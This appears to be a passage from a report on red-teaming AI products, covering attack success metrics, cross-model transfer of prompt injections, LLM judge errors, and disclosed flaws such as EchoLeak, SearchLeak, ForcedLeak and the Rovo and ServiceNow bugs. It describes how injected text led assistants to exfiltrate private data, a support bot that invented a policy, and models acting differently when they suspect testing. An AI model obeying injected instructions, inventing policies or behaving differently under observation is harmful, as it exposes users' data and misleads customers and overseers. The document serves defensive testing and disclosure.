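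Attack success rates can look very different depending on whether they are measured per query or per challenge. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed a platform where users try to beat the protections on LLM applications, often to extract a secret. Only 1.97% of individual queries succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on because they kept trying. A vendor could therefore make its product sound far safer by quoting only the per-query rate.

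The attack success rate also depends on who is attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which over 500 participants attacked the same scenarios with and without added defences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3% without a prompt-injection filter and 23.8% with one. The rate was probably higher because different people attacked the two versions, or because participants reused what they had learned on one of them, rather than because the filter made the model more vulnerable.

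A large total can also include many near-identical attacks. Gray Swan removed exact duplicates from the second competition, but the remaining attacks included a group of 63 successful ones that differed by only a few words, all written by one participant. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) describes research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A vendor should therefore ask how many different weaknesses a tester found as well as how many attacks succeeded.

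The ranking of models can depend on the kind of attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of the network company Cisco tested models with single prompts and with conversations over several turns, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. A single-prompt score could therefore mislead a vendor whose assistant holds long conversations.

### Why attacks on robust models worked on weaker ones

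After the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Of these, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten other models rarely worked on Opus, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded.

The researchers suggest that successful attacks on robust models exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while weaker models are also vulnerable to simpler attacks. Selection explains part of the pattern, since an attack that has beaten a robust model has already passed a harder test. But it cannot explain all of it, because if the models' weaknesses were unrelated, an attack that beat Opus would be no more likely than any other to beat Qwen.

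The group of 63 near-identical attacks is further evidence of shared weaknesses, because together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The first competition produced a similar pattern, and models from the same developer often had the same weak points. In a talk on that competition, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou estimated that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models.

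These transfer rates are rough. The Opus figures are based on only 44 attacks, and participants sometimes adapted attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look easier. Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally worked on, which supports OWASP's advice to run each attack many times.

### What this means for a vendor that buys its model

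The choice of model matters, since the least robust model in the second competition failed 17 times as often as the most robust. General leaderboards are a poor guide to robustness, because the correlation between capability and robustness across all the models was weak and could easily have been due to chance. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

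Transfer creates a risk for vendors that use more than one model. The email vendor might test its assistant with a robust model and later send routine requests to a cheaper one. Attacks that work on the first model will often work on the second, which may also be vulnerable to many attacks that failed on the first. The vendor would need to repeat its tests on the cheaper model. It also can't rely on limiting each user's requests, because an attacker can practise on another company's model and then try the successful attacks on the vendor's assistant.

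Published attack sets can make a product look safer than it is. To prevent misuse, Gray Swan released only 95 attacks from the second competition, all of which had beaten Qwen but no closed model. A vendor that rents one of the closed models in the competition could therefore get a nearly perfect score on these attacks and learn very little. Gray Swan offers to test models on the full set, which would be much harder.

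Model developers publish their own figures, but VentureBeat found in 2026 that they measured different things. Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent, including some results after repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of agent, and Google published no figures for prompt injection.

The attack success rate also depends on the route. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), an automated attacker beat GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attempts but 3.77% of attempts through tools and outside content, which is the relevant figure for the email vendor.

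Dziemian and colleagues conclude that vendors should limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions, because better training alone has not solved the problem. After about 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed in a public challenge, the software developer Willison (2026) was impressed by how hard such attacks had become, but he still advised against using a system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. For the email assistant, requiring the user's approval before sending would protect the user more than choosing a model with a slightly better score.

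### How closely a competition resembles a real attack

The second competition compared models fairly. Gray Swan hid the models' names, randomized which one each participant saw first, and gave the models the same scenarios where their abilities allowed. Most models were each tested by 130 to 160 people. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the rates, which depend heavily on the competition's rules.

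Those rules made attacks easier in some ways. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers had also asked for developers' filters to be switched off. A stranger who emails the assistant would know much less and might have to get past several filters. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single-message attack.

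The attack success rates make the models look safer than they are, because they are averages over everyone who took part, including beginners. A skilled attacker could beat the average even with less information. On the platform that Mulla and colleagues studied, 41.1% of users never solved a challenge, and one user made more than a sixth of all the attempts. Real attackers may also have weeks to work on one company, and stealing money or secrets may motivate them more than a prize would.

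Prizes influence what people look for. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, which rewarded short prompts more than realistic ones. Volunteers could also choose their targets, so nobody had to keep working on a tedious but dangerous weakness, whereas a company can assign a hired tester to spend a week on the permission checks.

The products were simulations, and their realism may have affected the results. Attacks succeeded in 2.5% of attempts on coding agents, whose scenarios came from real transcripts. They succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with other tools, which were often simulated by an LLM or prepared text. The researchers suspect that models may have resisted better in the more realistic scenarios because those scenarios resembled their safety training. Some recent models also output statements that they may be undergoing a test,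 and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (November 2026) reports Anthropic's view that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### How often LLM judges agree with experts

Every attack success rate depends on how attempts are judged. Sometimes ordinary code is enough to check whether an attempt succeeded. In most scenarios of the second competition, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and the email vendor could check its test server for outgoing messages in the same way. Judging whether text is harmful or misleading is harder, and studies have reached different conclusions about how well LLM judges do it.

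*MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate Android apps, used an LLM judge only for cases that code could not settle. A human expert relabelled 76 of these cases and agreed with the judge on 70 (92.1%). Most disagreements were about whether the agent had read the hostile text.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with two safety experts on 270 responses. The judge matched the experts in 86.7% of cases, missed 26 harmful responses and wrongly flagged ten safe ones. The paper gives the false positive rate as 3.7%, but this divides the ten by all 270 responses instead of only the safe ones. Its other figures imply that only about 75 responses were safe, which makes the rate about 13%.

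*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that accept audio, found that the judge agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 responses. The judge missed three of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe, but flagged 43 (13.7%) of the 314 they considered safe. In all 43, the model had refused the request and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger, so the judge had apparently flagged them because of their topic.

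*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It compared four automatic judges with human labels for 6,642 responses from models under attack, and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than guessing. However, people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals, the easy cases to classify. The study therefore shows that judges are bad at separating real successes from false alarms in difficult cases, but not that half of all their verdicts are wrong.

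False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The failure rate that the judge reports is then *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The *SARSteer* results give *s* = 98.4% and *f* = 13.7%, which lead to these figures:

| True failure rate | Rate the judge reports | Flagged answers that are real failures |
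|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.7% | None |
| 0.5% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 14.5% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 22.2% | 44% |
| 37% (as in the study) | 45% | 81% |

Suppose the email assistant fails in 1% of 10,000 tests. The judge would catch about 98 of the 100 real failures but also flag about 1,356 safe answers. If engineers halved the true failure rate, the reported rate would fall only from 14.5% to 14.1%, and they might conclude their work had no effect.

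A judge might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary email summaries than on answers to dangerous questions. But even a 1% false alarm rate would make a true failure rate of 1% look like almost 2%.

In principle, the vendor could solve the formula for *p* and correct the result, but the correction would be unreliable here because a sample of 314 safe answers leaves the false alarm rate uncertain by almost four percentage points either way. It would be better for people to read all of the roughly 1,454 flagged answers, which takes much less time than reading 10,000. They should also read a sample of the answers the judge passed, since it will miss some failures.

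Automated attackers make the problem worse because they may keep trying until the judge reports a success. If the judge had a false alarm rate of 13.7%, ten independent attempts on a perfectly safe product would have a 77% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an attack that generates many variations of a prompt. It had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

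Adding more judges does not reliably help. For some kinds of request in the same study, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### Human and automated attackers

Mulla and colleagues found that users' attacks solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they used any automation, compared with 47.6% when they worked by hand. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual sessions eight, so the extra attempts probably explain much of the difference.

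Users chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled experiment, and those who could write attack software may also have been more skilled. The classification favoured automation, because the researchers began by labelling sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with over 1,000 as automated. Someone who lost interest after three tries therefore counted as a manual failure. But people tended to automate their attacks on harder challenges, which would make automation look worse. The figures show that software is good at persisting, but we can't tell from them how much it would improve a given tester's results.

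Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search on the same 29 scenarios. The search used an LLM to rewrite its attacks in response to feedback. It succeeded in 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries, while in every scenario at least one person succeeded.

The human total combines results from up to several hundred people, whereas the automated search ran once on each scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This is good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that one automated run will miss, but weak evidence that a single hired expert would beat the software.

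The same study shows that a fixed list of attacks can miss weaknesses that an adaptive search finds. In its tests, a standard attack from a public benchmark never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so a vendor that ran only the benchmark would have recorded a perfect score. An automated search that could adapt succeeded in 75% of scenarios, typically after about 58 queries.

Human testing is also expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven experts spent 144 hours writing attacks for about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model, so each success cost about $52. That may be good value if the attacks reveal different weaknesses, but a vendor could not afford to repeat the test after every update.

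Automated attackers have improved since the 2025 comparisons. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that carries out red-teaming while a person sets the direction, and cites a benchmark in which leading models solved up to 61% of 70 challenges on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) introduced a model the company trained as an attacker through self-play, in which models learn by competing with one another. OpenAI built it partly because its existing methods could not keep up and its latest models had already mastered the common robustness tests.

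### Whether testing still needs experts at every stage

In 2025, professional AI product testers still described the work as a job for experts. In the AI Verify Foundation's report on Singapore's pilot, David Sully of Advai called adversarial testing "an expert-led craft". Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC wrote that LLM judges should supplement expert judgement, not replace it, especially when the stakes are high. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) made a similar argument about the whole red-teaming process, partly because red-teamers had no standard definition of success that could guide automation.

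The case for having people write every attack has since become much weaker. Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarises a December 2025 study with Stanford University in which purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human professionals at real penetration testing, at a fraction of the cost. A year later, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). The institute reports that both models succeeded without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Few human teams could do the same work for that price, although nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

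A program can check whether an attacker has broken into a network, but much of the testing of an email assistant needs someone who knows the customers' field well enough to recognise a failure. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) concluded that fully autonomous teams performed only as well as their knowledge of the field allowed. The study looked closely at only three challenges and used models that are now out of date, so newer models may need less help. Someone would still have to tell them what a particular vendor's customers consider harmful.

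The evidence on judges is a stronger reason to keep people involved, because a better attacker produces more apparent successes and somebody has to find out which are real. The email vendor could reasonably let an AI tester write and run most of the attacks, and have its experts choose the goals, check the flagged results and decide which ones matter. It should also isolate the AI tester from live systems as carefully as it isolates the assistant.

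## Flaws reported in products already in use

Competitions mostly use simulated products, but outside researchers also attack real ones after launch and publish some of the flaws they find. The vendor either did not find those flaws before launch or did not fix them.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office software. In January 2025, the security start-up Aim Security warned Microsoft that an outsider could steal a Copilot user's data by sending them an email, even if the user didn't click on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and made it public on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

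EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft knew of no case of anyone exploiting it. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

An attacker could use Copilot against its user because Copilot could access private data, read text from outsiders, and send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and expects the same security problem in any system that has all three.

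An assistant can leak data even without a tool for sending mail, because opening a web page or displaying an image from the internet sends a request to somebody's server, and that request can carry data. Asking the user to approve outgoing messages would therefore protect the email assistant only partly. Its vendor can't do much about the other two conditions, since customers buy the product to read private mail, much of it from strangers. So testers should look for every way the assistant can send data out.

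Microsoft had anticipated such attacks, so Copilot filtered for hidden instructions and restricted the links and images allowed in its answers. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper analysing the flaw, describes a chain of steps that each bypassed a particular safeguard. A tester who confirmed that each safeguard worked in the usual case could have approved them all.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the Copilot flaw. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company attempted a fix in April and then discovered related problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, thought five months was very long for a flaw like this. He attributed some of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain the problem to them.

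Willison saw less novelty in EchoLeak, which he described as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Although the class of flaw was well known, Aim's researchers still needed about three months to work out how Copilot operated and where it was weak. Testers who understood indirect prompt injection well could still miss EchoLeak in the 50 to 100 hours typical of Singapore's pilot.

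Gruss expects such flaws to continue until developers redesign agents, because today's agents process trusted instructions and untrusted data together. He suggests that models could become better at distinguishing the two, or that the software around them could impose controls that do not depend on the model's judgement. Vendors that rent their models from another company can only add the controls.

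### Later flaws in Copilot

The security company Varonis has since published three more Copilot flaws. In each, an attacker could put instructions for Copilot in a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and a user only had to click the link once for Copilot to follow them.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes the first flaw, which was in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The flaw put the user's location, recently opened files and past conversations at risk. It did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers. Varonis advises vendors to make sure safeguards still apply to repeated and follow-up requests, which testers can easily overlook if they only use single prompts.

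SearchLeak, which followed in June 2026, did affect business customers. An attacker could have stolen emails, calendar entries and any files the victim could open through Copilot's enterprise search. One-time security codes were an especially urgent concern because a thief could use them within minutes to get into other accounts. Taler writes in *SearchLeak* (2026) that the researchers were surprised that the technique worked in the enterprise product, which was supposed to have extra guardrails.

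SearchLeak combined prompt injection with two much older kinds of web flaw. Taler notes that each of the three might have seemed manageable on its own. If a vendor has one team test prompts and another test the website, each could find its own part of a similar attack and give it a low priority, so someone needs to review both teams' findings together.

The severity ratings also differed. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, but SearchLeak's CVSS score was 6.5, which is medium. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the lower score to the click that the attack required. Needing one click gives a large company little protection. If an attacker sent the link to 500 employees and each independently had a 1% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click would be about 99%.

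Reprompt and SearchLeak had the same way in, although they affected different products. When researchers report a flaw in one of a vendor's products, the vendor should therefore test its others for the same flaw. This connection is more useful than The Next Web's claim that EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak each bypassed protections that the previous fix should have established. That claim is too strong, because Reprompt affected a different product from the other two.

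The third flaw, which Varonis named CoSnitch, was again in Copilot Personal. It exposed data from connected email, file and calendar accounts and allowed an attacker to plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory. The instructions would stay there until the user found and deleted them, even if the user changed their password. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the researchers learned of an undocumented feature from Copilot's explanation of why an attack would fail. The email vendor could check for similar leaks by having testers question the assistant about its safeguards and compare the answers with what the vendor meant to make public.

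### Salesforce, Slack, Atlassian and ServiceNow

The security company Noma found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, that exposed customer records. The flaw, called ForcedLeak, had a CVSS score of 9.4 and affected companies that used Web-to-Lead, which turns enquiries from a web form into sales records, according to The Hacker News (2025). Anyone who could fill in the form could submit text for the agent to read.

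The Agentforce flaw arose partly because Salesforce's software still trusted a web domain whose registration had expired. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce secured the domain again and stopped Agentforce from sending data to addresses outside an approved list. A test run while Salesforce still held the domain might reasonably have found nothing wrong with it.

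In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor reported that someone could post a message in a public Slack channel and use it to extract data from private channels they could not enter. Slack announced a patch the next day. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* describes a narrower danger, in which an employee uses Slack AI to deliver phishing links to colleagues. In both accounts, the attacker already belongs to the workspace, so a vendor that tested only for attacks by outsiders would have missed the problem.

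Researchers have found two flaws in Rovo, Atlassian's assistant for Jira and Confluence. Varonis discovered one of them, in which a prepared link could make Rovo disclose anything the user could access. According to Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), this can include Slack, Google and Microsoft 365 data, because companies connect those services to Rovo. The same access makes Rovo useful, so Varonis advises customers to disconnect the services they don't need and to keep legal, personnel and financial material where Rovo can't access it.

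The other Rovo flaw involved hidden instructions in material such as an uploaded file. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that the attack worked even after an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting did not remove Rovo's ability to open web addresses. According to The Hacker News (2026), nobody else has independently confirmed this bypass. A tester can easily check for the same problem in the email assistant by turning off each ability that has a switch and confirming that the assistant has lost it.

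ServiceNow, which sells software for running company help desks and other internal services, had a more conventional weakness. Someone without an account could impersonate any user using that person's email address, even if the customer required a second login step. AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, considered the impersonation alone a relatively small risk. It became critical because the impersonator could also give orders to an AI agent, and AppOmni showed that these orders could make an agent create a new administrator account.

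AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability discovered to date, though its severity score was 9.3, according to CyberScoop, slightly below ForcedLeak's. The flaw arose after ServiceNow took an interface that let outside chat programs reach its older chatbot and extended it to AI agents that could change records. A login arrangement that is tolerable for a chatbot with a few fixed tasks may be dangerous for an agent, so adding an agent is a reason to retest the software it connects to.

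| Product and flaw | Class of flaw | Data or access at risk | Finder | Time from report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Indirect prompt injection by email | Emails, files and chats | Aim Security | About 5 months |
| Copilot Personal (Reprompt) | Prompt injection through a link | Personal details, files and conversations | Varonis | About 5 months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | Prompt injection through a link, with two web flaws | Emails, security codes, calendars and files | Taler, of Varonis | Unknown |
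| Copilot Personal (CoSnitch) | Prompt injection through a link or web page | Connected accounts and the assistant's memory | Varonis | About 8 months |
| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | Indirect prompt injection through a web form | Customer records | Noma | 6 weeks at most |
| Slack AI | Indirect prompt injection from a public channel | Private-channel messages | PromptArmor | Patch announced a day after publication |
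| Atlassian Rovo (RovoBlast) | Prompt injection through a link | Jira, Confluence and connected services | Varonis | About 8 months |
| Atlassian Rovo (uploaded file) | Indirect prompt injection | Jira, Confluence and connected services | PromptArmor | Unrepaired after 74 days; later status unconfirmed |
| ServiceNow AI agents | Faulty login checks | Almost anything an administrator can reach | AppOmni | 1 week for most hosted customers |

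ServiceNow's repair was by far the fastest of those with known dates. It mainly involved correcting login checks, which engineers can test without having to predict how a model will respond to new wording. The table has too few cases to show that this explains the difference. A vendor whose testers find a prompt-injection flaw two weeks before launch may need more than two weeks to fix it. The vendor can leave the feature switched off until then, whereas customers used Copilot for months while Microsoft worked on EchoLeak.

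### Failures without an attacker

Cursor sells an AI coding tool by subscription. In April 2025, some customers were logged out whenever they switched devices, and one asked support why. "Sam", an AI model, replied that a subscription covered only one device "as a core security feature", according to eWeek.

Cursor had no such policy. The story spread quickly among developers. Fortune reported that some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, while others complained that the company had not been open about using a bot. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, publicly acknowledged the error.

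Nobody had tried to trick the assistant. The customer asked a reasonable question about a real fault, and the invented policy was believable because it explained what the customer had just experienced. Testers could look for this kind of error by describing real problems that the company's documents do not cover, then checking whether the assistant replies that it has no answer. Guardrails AI tested for invented facts in much the same way with its simulated travellers at Changi Airport.

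The tester also needs to consider what the customer will do with the answer. A wrong explanation of a menu might waste a few minutes of someone's time, but Cursor lost subscribers because its AI explained the contract incorrectly. The company could have limited the damage by labelling the replies as AI-generated and passing policy questions to a person.

The ordinary code around a model can also fail, even when the model works properly. Microsoft 365 Copilot processed emails in users' sent and draft folders despite confidentiality labels that should have prevented this. Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue", according to Enterprise Security Tech. It began rolling out a fix but did not disclose how many organisations were affected. The email vendor could catch a fault like this with a simple automatic test that puts a labelled message in every folder and checks that none appears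 in a summary.

### How outsiders report a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw usually demonstrates it on their own account, writes instructions for reproducing it, and sends them privately to the vendor or to a bug bounty platform. The vendor confirms the problem, decides how urgent it is, and fixes it. The researcher may then check the fix and publish the findings. Many flaws also get a number in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which helps customers and security teams refer to the same problem.

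The RovoBlast record on the bounty platform Bugcrowd gives dates for most of these stages. According to loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, the researcher reported the flaw on 4 November 2025. Atlassian accepted the report 63 days later and paid $6,000, then took another 183 days to deploy a fix, so most of the delay came after it had agreed that the flaw was real. The researcher confirmed that the fix worked before the details were made public.

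Atlassian thanked PromptArmor for its report in May 2026 and gave it a case number, but PromptArmor says it received no reply to its later messages. In August, PromptArmor published the flaw, which was still unrepaired. This allowed customers to restrict Rovo but also alerted attackers to the flaw. With EchoLeak, Aim waited to publish until Microsoft had finished its repairs, so customers were unaware of a serious risk for five months. Vendors can make it easier for researchers to wait for a repair by replying to their messages.

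Researchers also face legal uncertainty. A product's terms of use may prohibit the adversarial prompts researchers need to send, so someone who reports a flaw in good faith could lose their account or receive a lawyer's letter. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI companies should promise legal protection to researchers who follow agreed rules. They also proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security flaws, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone they concern.

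The case for a shared system is strong in SaaS because many products have similar designs. Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025 and found the same way into Rovo by November. When Varonis published Reprompt the following January, it noted that two other security firms, Tenable and LayerX Security, had already discussed such links in research on ChatGPT and Perplexity. Other vendors could therefore learn about the problem from published work, but only if they followed research on competitors' products. A shared system could send them the reports directly. If the cause is in a rented model, the supplier and all its business customers may need the same report.

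A broader definition of a flaw would also help with cases like Cursor's, in which a customer received an invented policy. A bounty programme that covers only security could reject a report of this error because it isn't a security vulnerability. The customer went to Reddit and Hacker News instead, so Cursor had to correct the error in public.

Vendors have reasons for setting limits. A researcher who attacks a live service could expose another customer's data or slow the service for everyone. A broad promise not to sue might also protect someone who stole data and later called it research. Rules can reduce many of these risks. For example, the email assistant's vendor could allow testing only on mailboxes the researcher owns, require the researcher to stop once the flaw is clear, and ask for a set period to repair it before publication.

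The volume of reports is harder to deal with. Salesforce's bounty programme receives thousands of reports a year, and a programme that paid for every wrong answer from a chatbot could attract many times that number. It seems reasonable for a vendor to accept reports of any harmful output but pay only for those with serious consequences. This would cost less than investigating everything at the same depth, and the vendor would still hear about problems its own testers had not thought of.

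### What disclosures can establish about earlier testing

Microsoft's testing missed EchoLeak and SearchLeak, even though Copilots were among the first 100 products its AI Red Team examined and Microsoft 365 Copilot had defences against this class of attack. If a company with that much experience can miss such flaws, a clean report from a small testing firm can't rule them out either.

Disclosures record only failures, because the public normally hears nothing when testers find a flaw before launch and engineers repair it. They therefore don't show that the testing was worthless. Suppose a new product has *N* serious flaws, testers find a share *t* of them before launch, and outsiders later find and publish a share *r* of the rest. The expected number of disclosures is then *N*(1 − *t*)*r*.

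A product would launch with four flaws if it started with 40 and its testers caught 90% of them, or if it started with eight and its testers caught half. If outsiders then found half of the remaining flaws, each product would have two disclosures, although the first vendor's testers had caught 36 flaws and the second's only four.

The share of flaws that outsiders find also varies by product. Copilot is one of the most widely used AI assistants, and Aim spent months studying it, while Varonis has returned to it repeatedly. A little-known product with the same weaknesses may never attract attention. Several of the finders also sell security services, and a flaw with a memorable name and an alarming description is good advertising for them. This affects which flaws the public hears about, though the flaws are no less real, since the vendors repaired most of them.

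Counting entries in the CVE catalogue would not solve the problem. As of 8 August 2026, The Hacker News had found no CVE number for either Rovo flaw, even though Atlassian had confirmed and fixed one of them. When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have no patch to install, which removes one of the usual reasons to publish an entry.

The absence of known attacks is also weak evidence that none occurred. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had misused EchoLeak or SearchLeak, and ServiceNow reported the same about its own flaw. These companies have the best access to the records, but Varonis notes that data leaving through an assistant can look exactly like the assistant's normal traffic, so a vendor might search its records and overlook a theft. The value of a vendor's statement depends on whether it kept logs that would have revealed one.

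Some flaws did not exist when the vendor first tested the product. Slack AI read only messages until 14 August 2024, when Slack let it read other kinds of material, and each new kind gives attackers another place to hide instructions. ServiceNow connected agents to an interface built for simpler chatbots, and Salesforce let a domain lapse. To learn from a disclosure, a vendor would need to know whether the flaw was present at launch, whether it was in the scope of the test, and whether the testers had enough time and access to find it. Vendors rarely publish any of this, although they could do so after fixing the flaw without helping attackers.

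## How findings are reported and what product teams do with them

Outside researchers can wait months for a vendor to fix a flaw, as happened with Atlassian's Rovo. Testers hired before launch can reach the product team more easily, but they still have to convince engineers that a flaw is real and managers that it is worth fixing.

### What goes into a finding

OWASP advises testers to record the test case, the evidence, the impact and specific recommendations for repair for each finding. It also suggests four severity levels for companies that have none. A critical finding is an immediate risk to safety or security, while a high one has significant ethical or operational consequences and needs a rapid response. Engineers plan repairs for medium findings and keep track of low ones.

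A separate OWASP project publishes a machine-readable report form with AIVSS, its scoring scheme for AI agents. The form requires the system's name, the date, the assessor's identity and the inputs to the severity score. The version number is optional, and the form has no fields for how often the failure recurred, the suggested fix or the result of a retest.

If a vendor rents its model and the supplier replaces it a week after the test, engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure. Unless the report gives the version tested, they can't tell whether the weakness has gone or the tester made a mistake.

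### A finding for the email assistant

Here is how testers might write up a hidden instruction that reached the email assistant. The product and the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Assistant forwards private mail after reading a supplier's invoice |
| Version tested | Assistant 2.3 in staging, with system prompt 41, the supplier's September model, all filters on and the sending tool on |
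| Who could cause it | Anyone who knows the user's email address; the attacker needs no account, and the user only has to ask for a summary |
| What happened | The assistant followed instructions hidden in an invoice and sent three client emails to an outside address; its summary did not mention them |
| Evidence | A trace of every run, and the test mail server's record of outgoing messages |
| Recurrence | 9 of 60 runs (15%) |
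| Consequence | A stranger receives confidential correspondence, which the vendor cannot recall |
| Severity | Critical |
| Likely cause | The model obeys text in messages, and the mail server accepts whatever the assistant sends |
| Suggested fix | Make the mail server reject any message that the user has not approved |
| Retest | Assistant 2.4: in 300 runs with reworded attacks, the assistant tried to send mail 41 times, and the server blocked every attempt |
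| Remaining risk | A hurried user may approve a message without reading it |

The recurrence entry includes the counts because 15% alone sounds more precise than it is. With nine failures in 60 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 26%.

The retest entry is more useful than the word "fixed" because it shows that the assistant still tried to send mail in about 14% of runs. The model is roughly as easy to fool as before, and only the server's check blocks the attack. An engineer who later wanted to remove that check to save users a click could read the entry and see why it is there.

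### Why severity is hard to rate

An ordinary software flaw usually behaves the same way under the same conditions. If a malformed file crashes a program, a tester can show this once and then assess the damage it could do. With a generative AI feature, the tester also has to decide how much it matters that the failure happens only some of the time.

How much a low failure rate should reduce a finding's severity depends on whether anyone is trying to cause the failure. If an email assistant misreports 1% of ordinary messages, the vendor can multiply that rate by the number of summaries to estimate how many will mislead users. But an attacker can keep sending malicious invoices until one works, so testers shouldn't lower the severity much just because most attempts fail.

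According to OWASP's red-teaming guide, when a model is right more than 90% of the time, a wrong answer during a test may be ordinary variation instead of the result of an attack. Testers can check by running the same requests without the hostile text and comparing the failure rates.

Severity also depends on what people expect of the product. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, an interview study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, distinguishes between what a model does and the policy or norm used to judge it. One interviewee, Paras, hoped that a client paying a billion dollars for a medical AI system would not use it to create swear words. He worried more that it would give wrong advice, which he would need medical experts to recognise.

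People agree about some harms more than others. Almost everyone would object if an email assistant leaked private mail, although a leak would do more damage at a law firm than at a florist. But if the assistant described women's emails as "emotional" more often than men's, two reviewers could accept the same figures and still rate the finding differently. A written policy would at least let them argue about the rule once instead of arguing about every finding.

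The cause may also lie in a model that the vendor doesn't control. Gavin, a security practitioner in the same study, said the solution to a flaw in a model is often to change the software around it. It therefore makes sense to rate the whole product, since a weakness in the model matters less if a permission check reliably contains it. The rating can still become out of date when the supplier releases a new model, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

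### OWASP's scoring scheme for agents

CVSS, the scale on which EchoLeak scored 9.3, rates conventional flaws by how easy they are to exploit and how much damage they can do. Assessors consider, for example, whether the attacker needs an account or the user's help, then rate the damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS 4.0, the version AIVSS builds on, rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems connected to it.

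OWASP released version 0.8 of AIVSS on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts with the CVSS score and adds points for features of an agent that could make the flaw more dangerous. Assessors give each of these ten features 0, 0.5 or 1:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- taking instructions in ordinary language
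- using information about its surroundings to decide what to do
- behaving differently when given the same input
- reasoning that people cannot inspect
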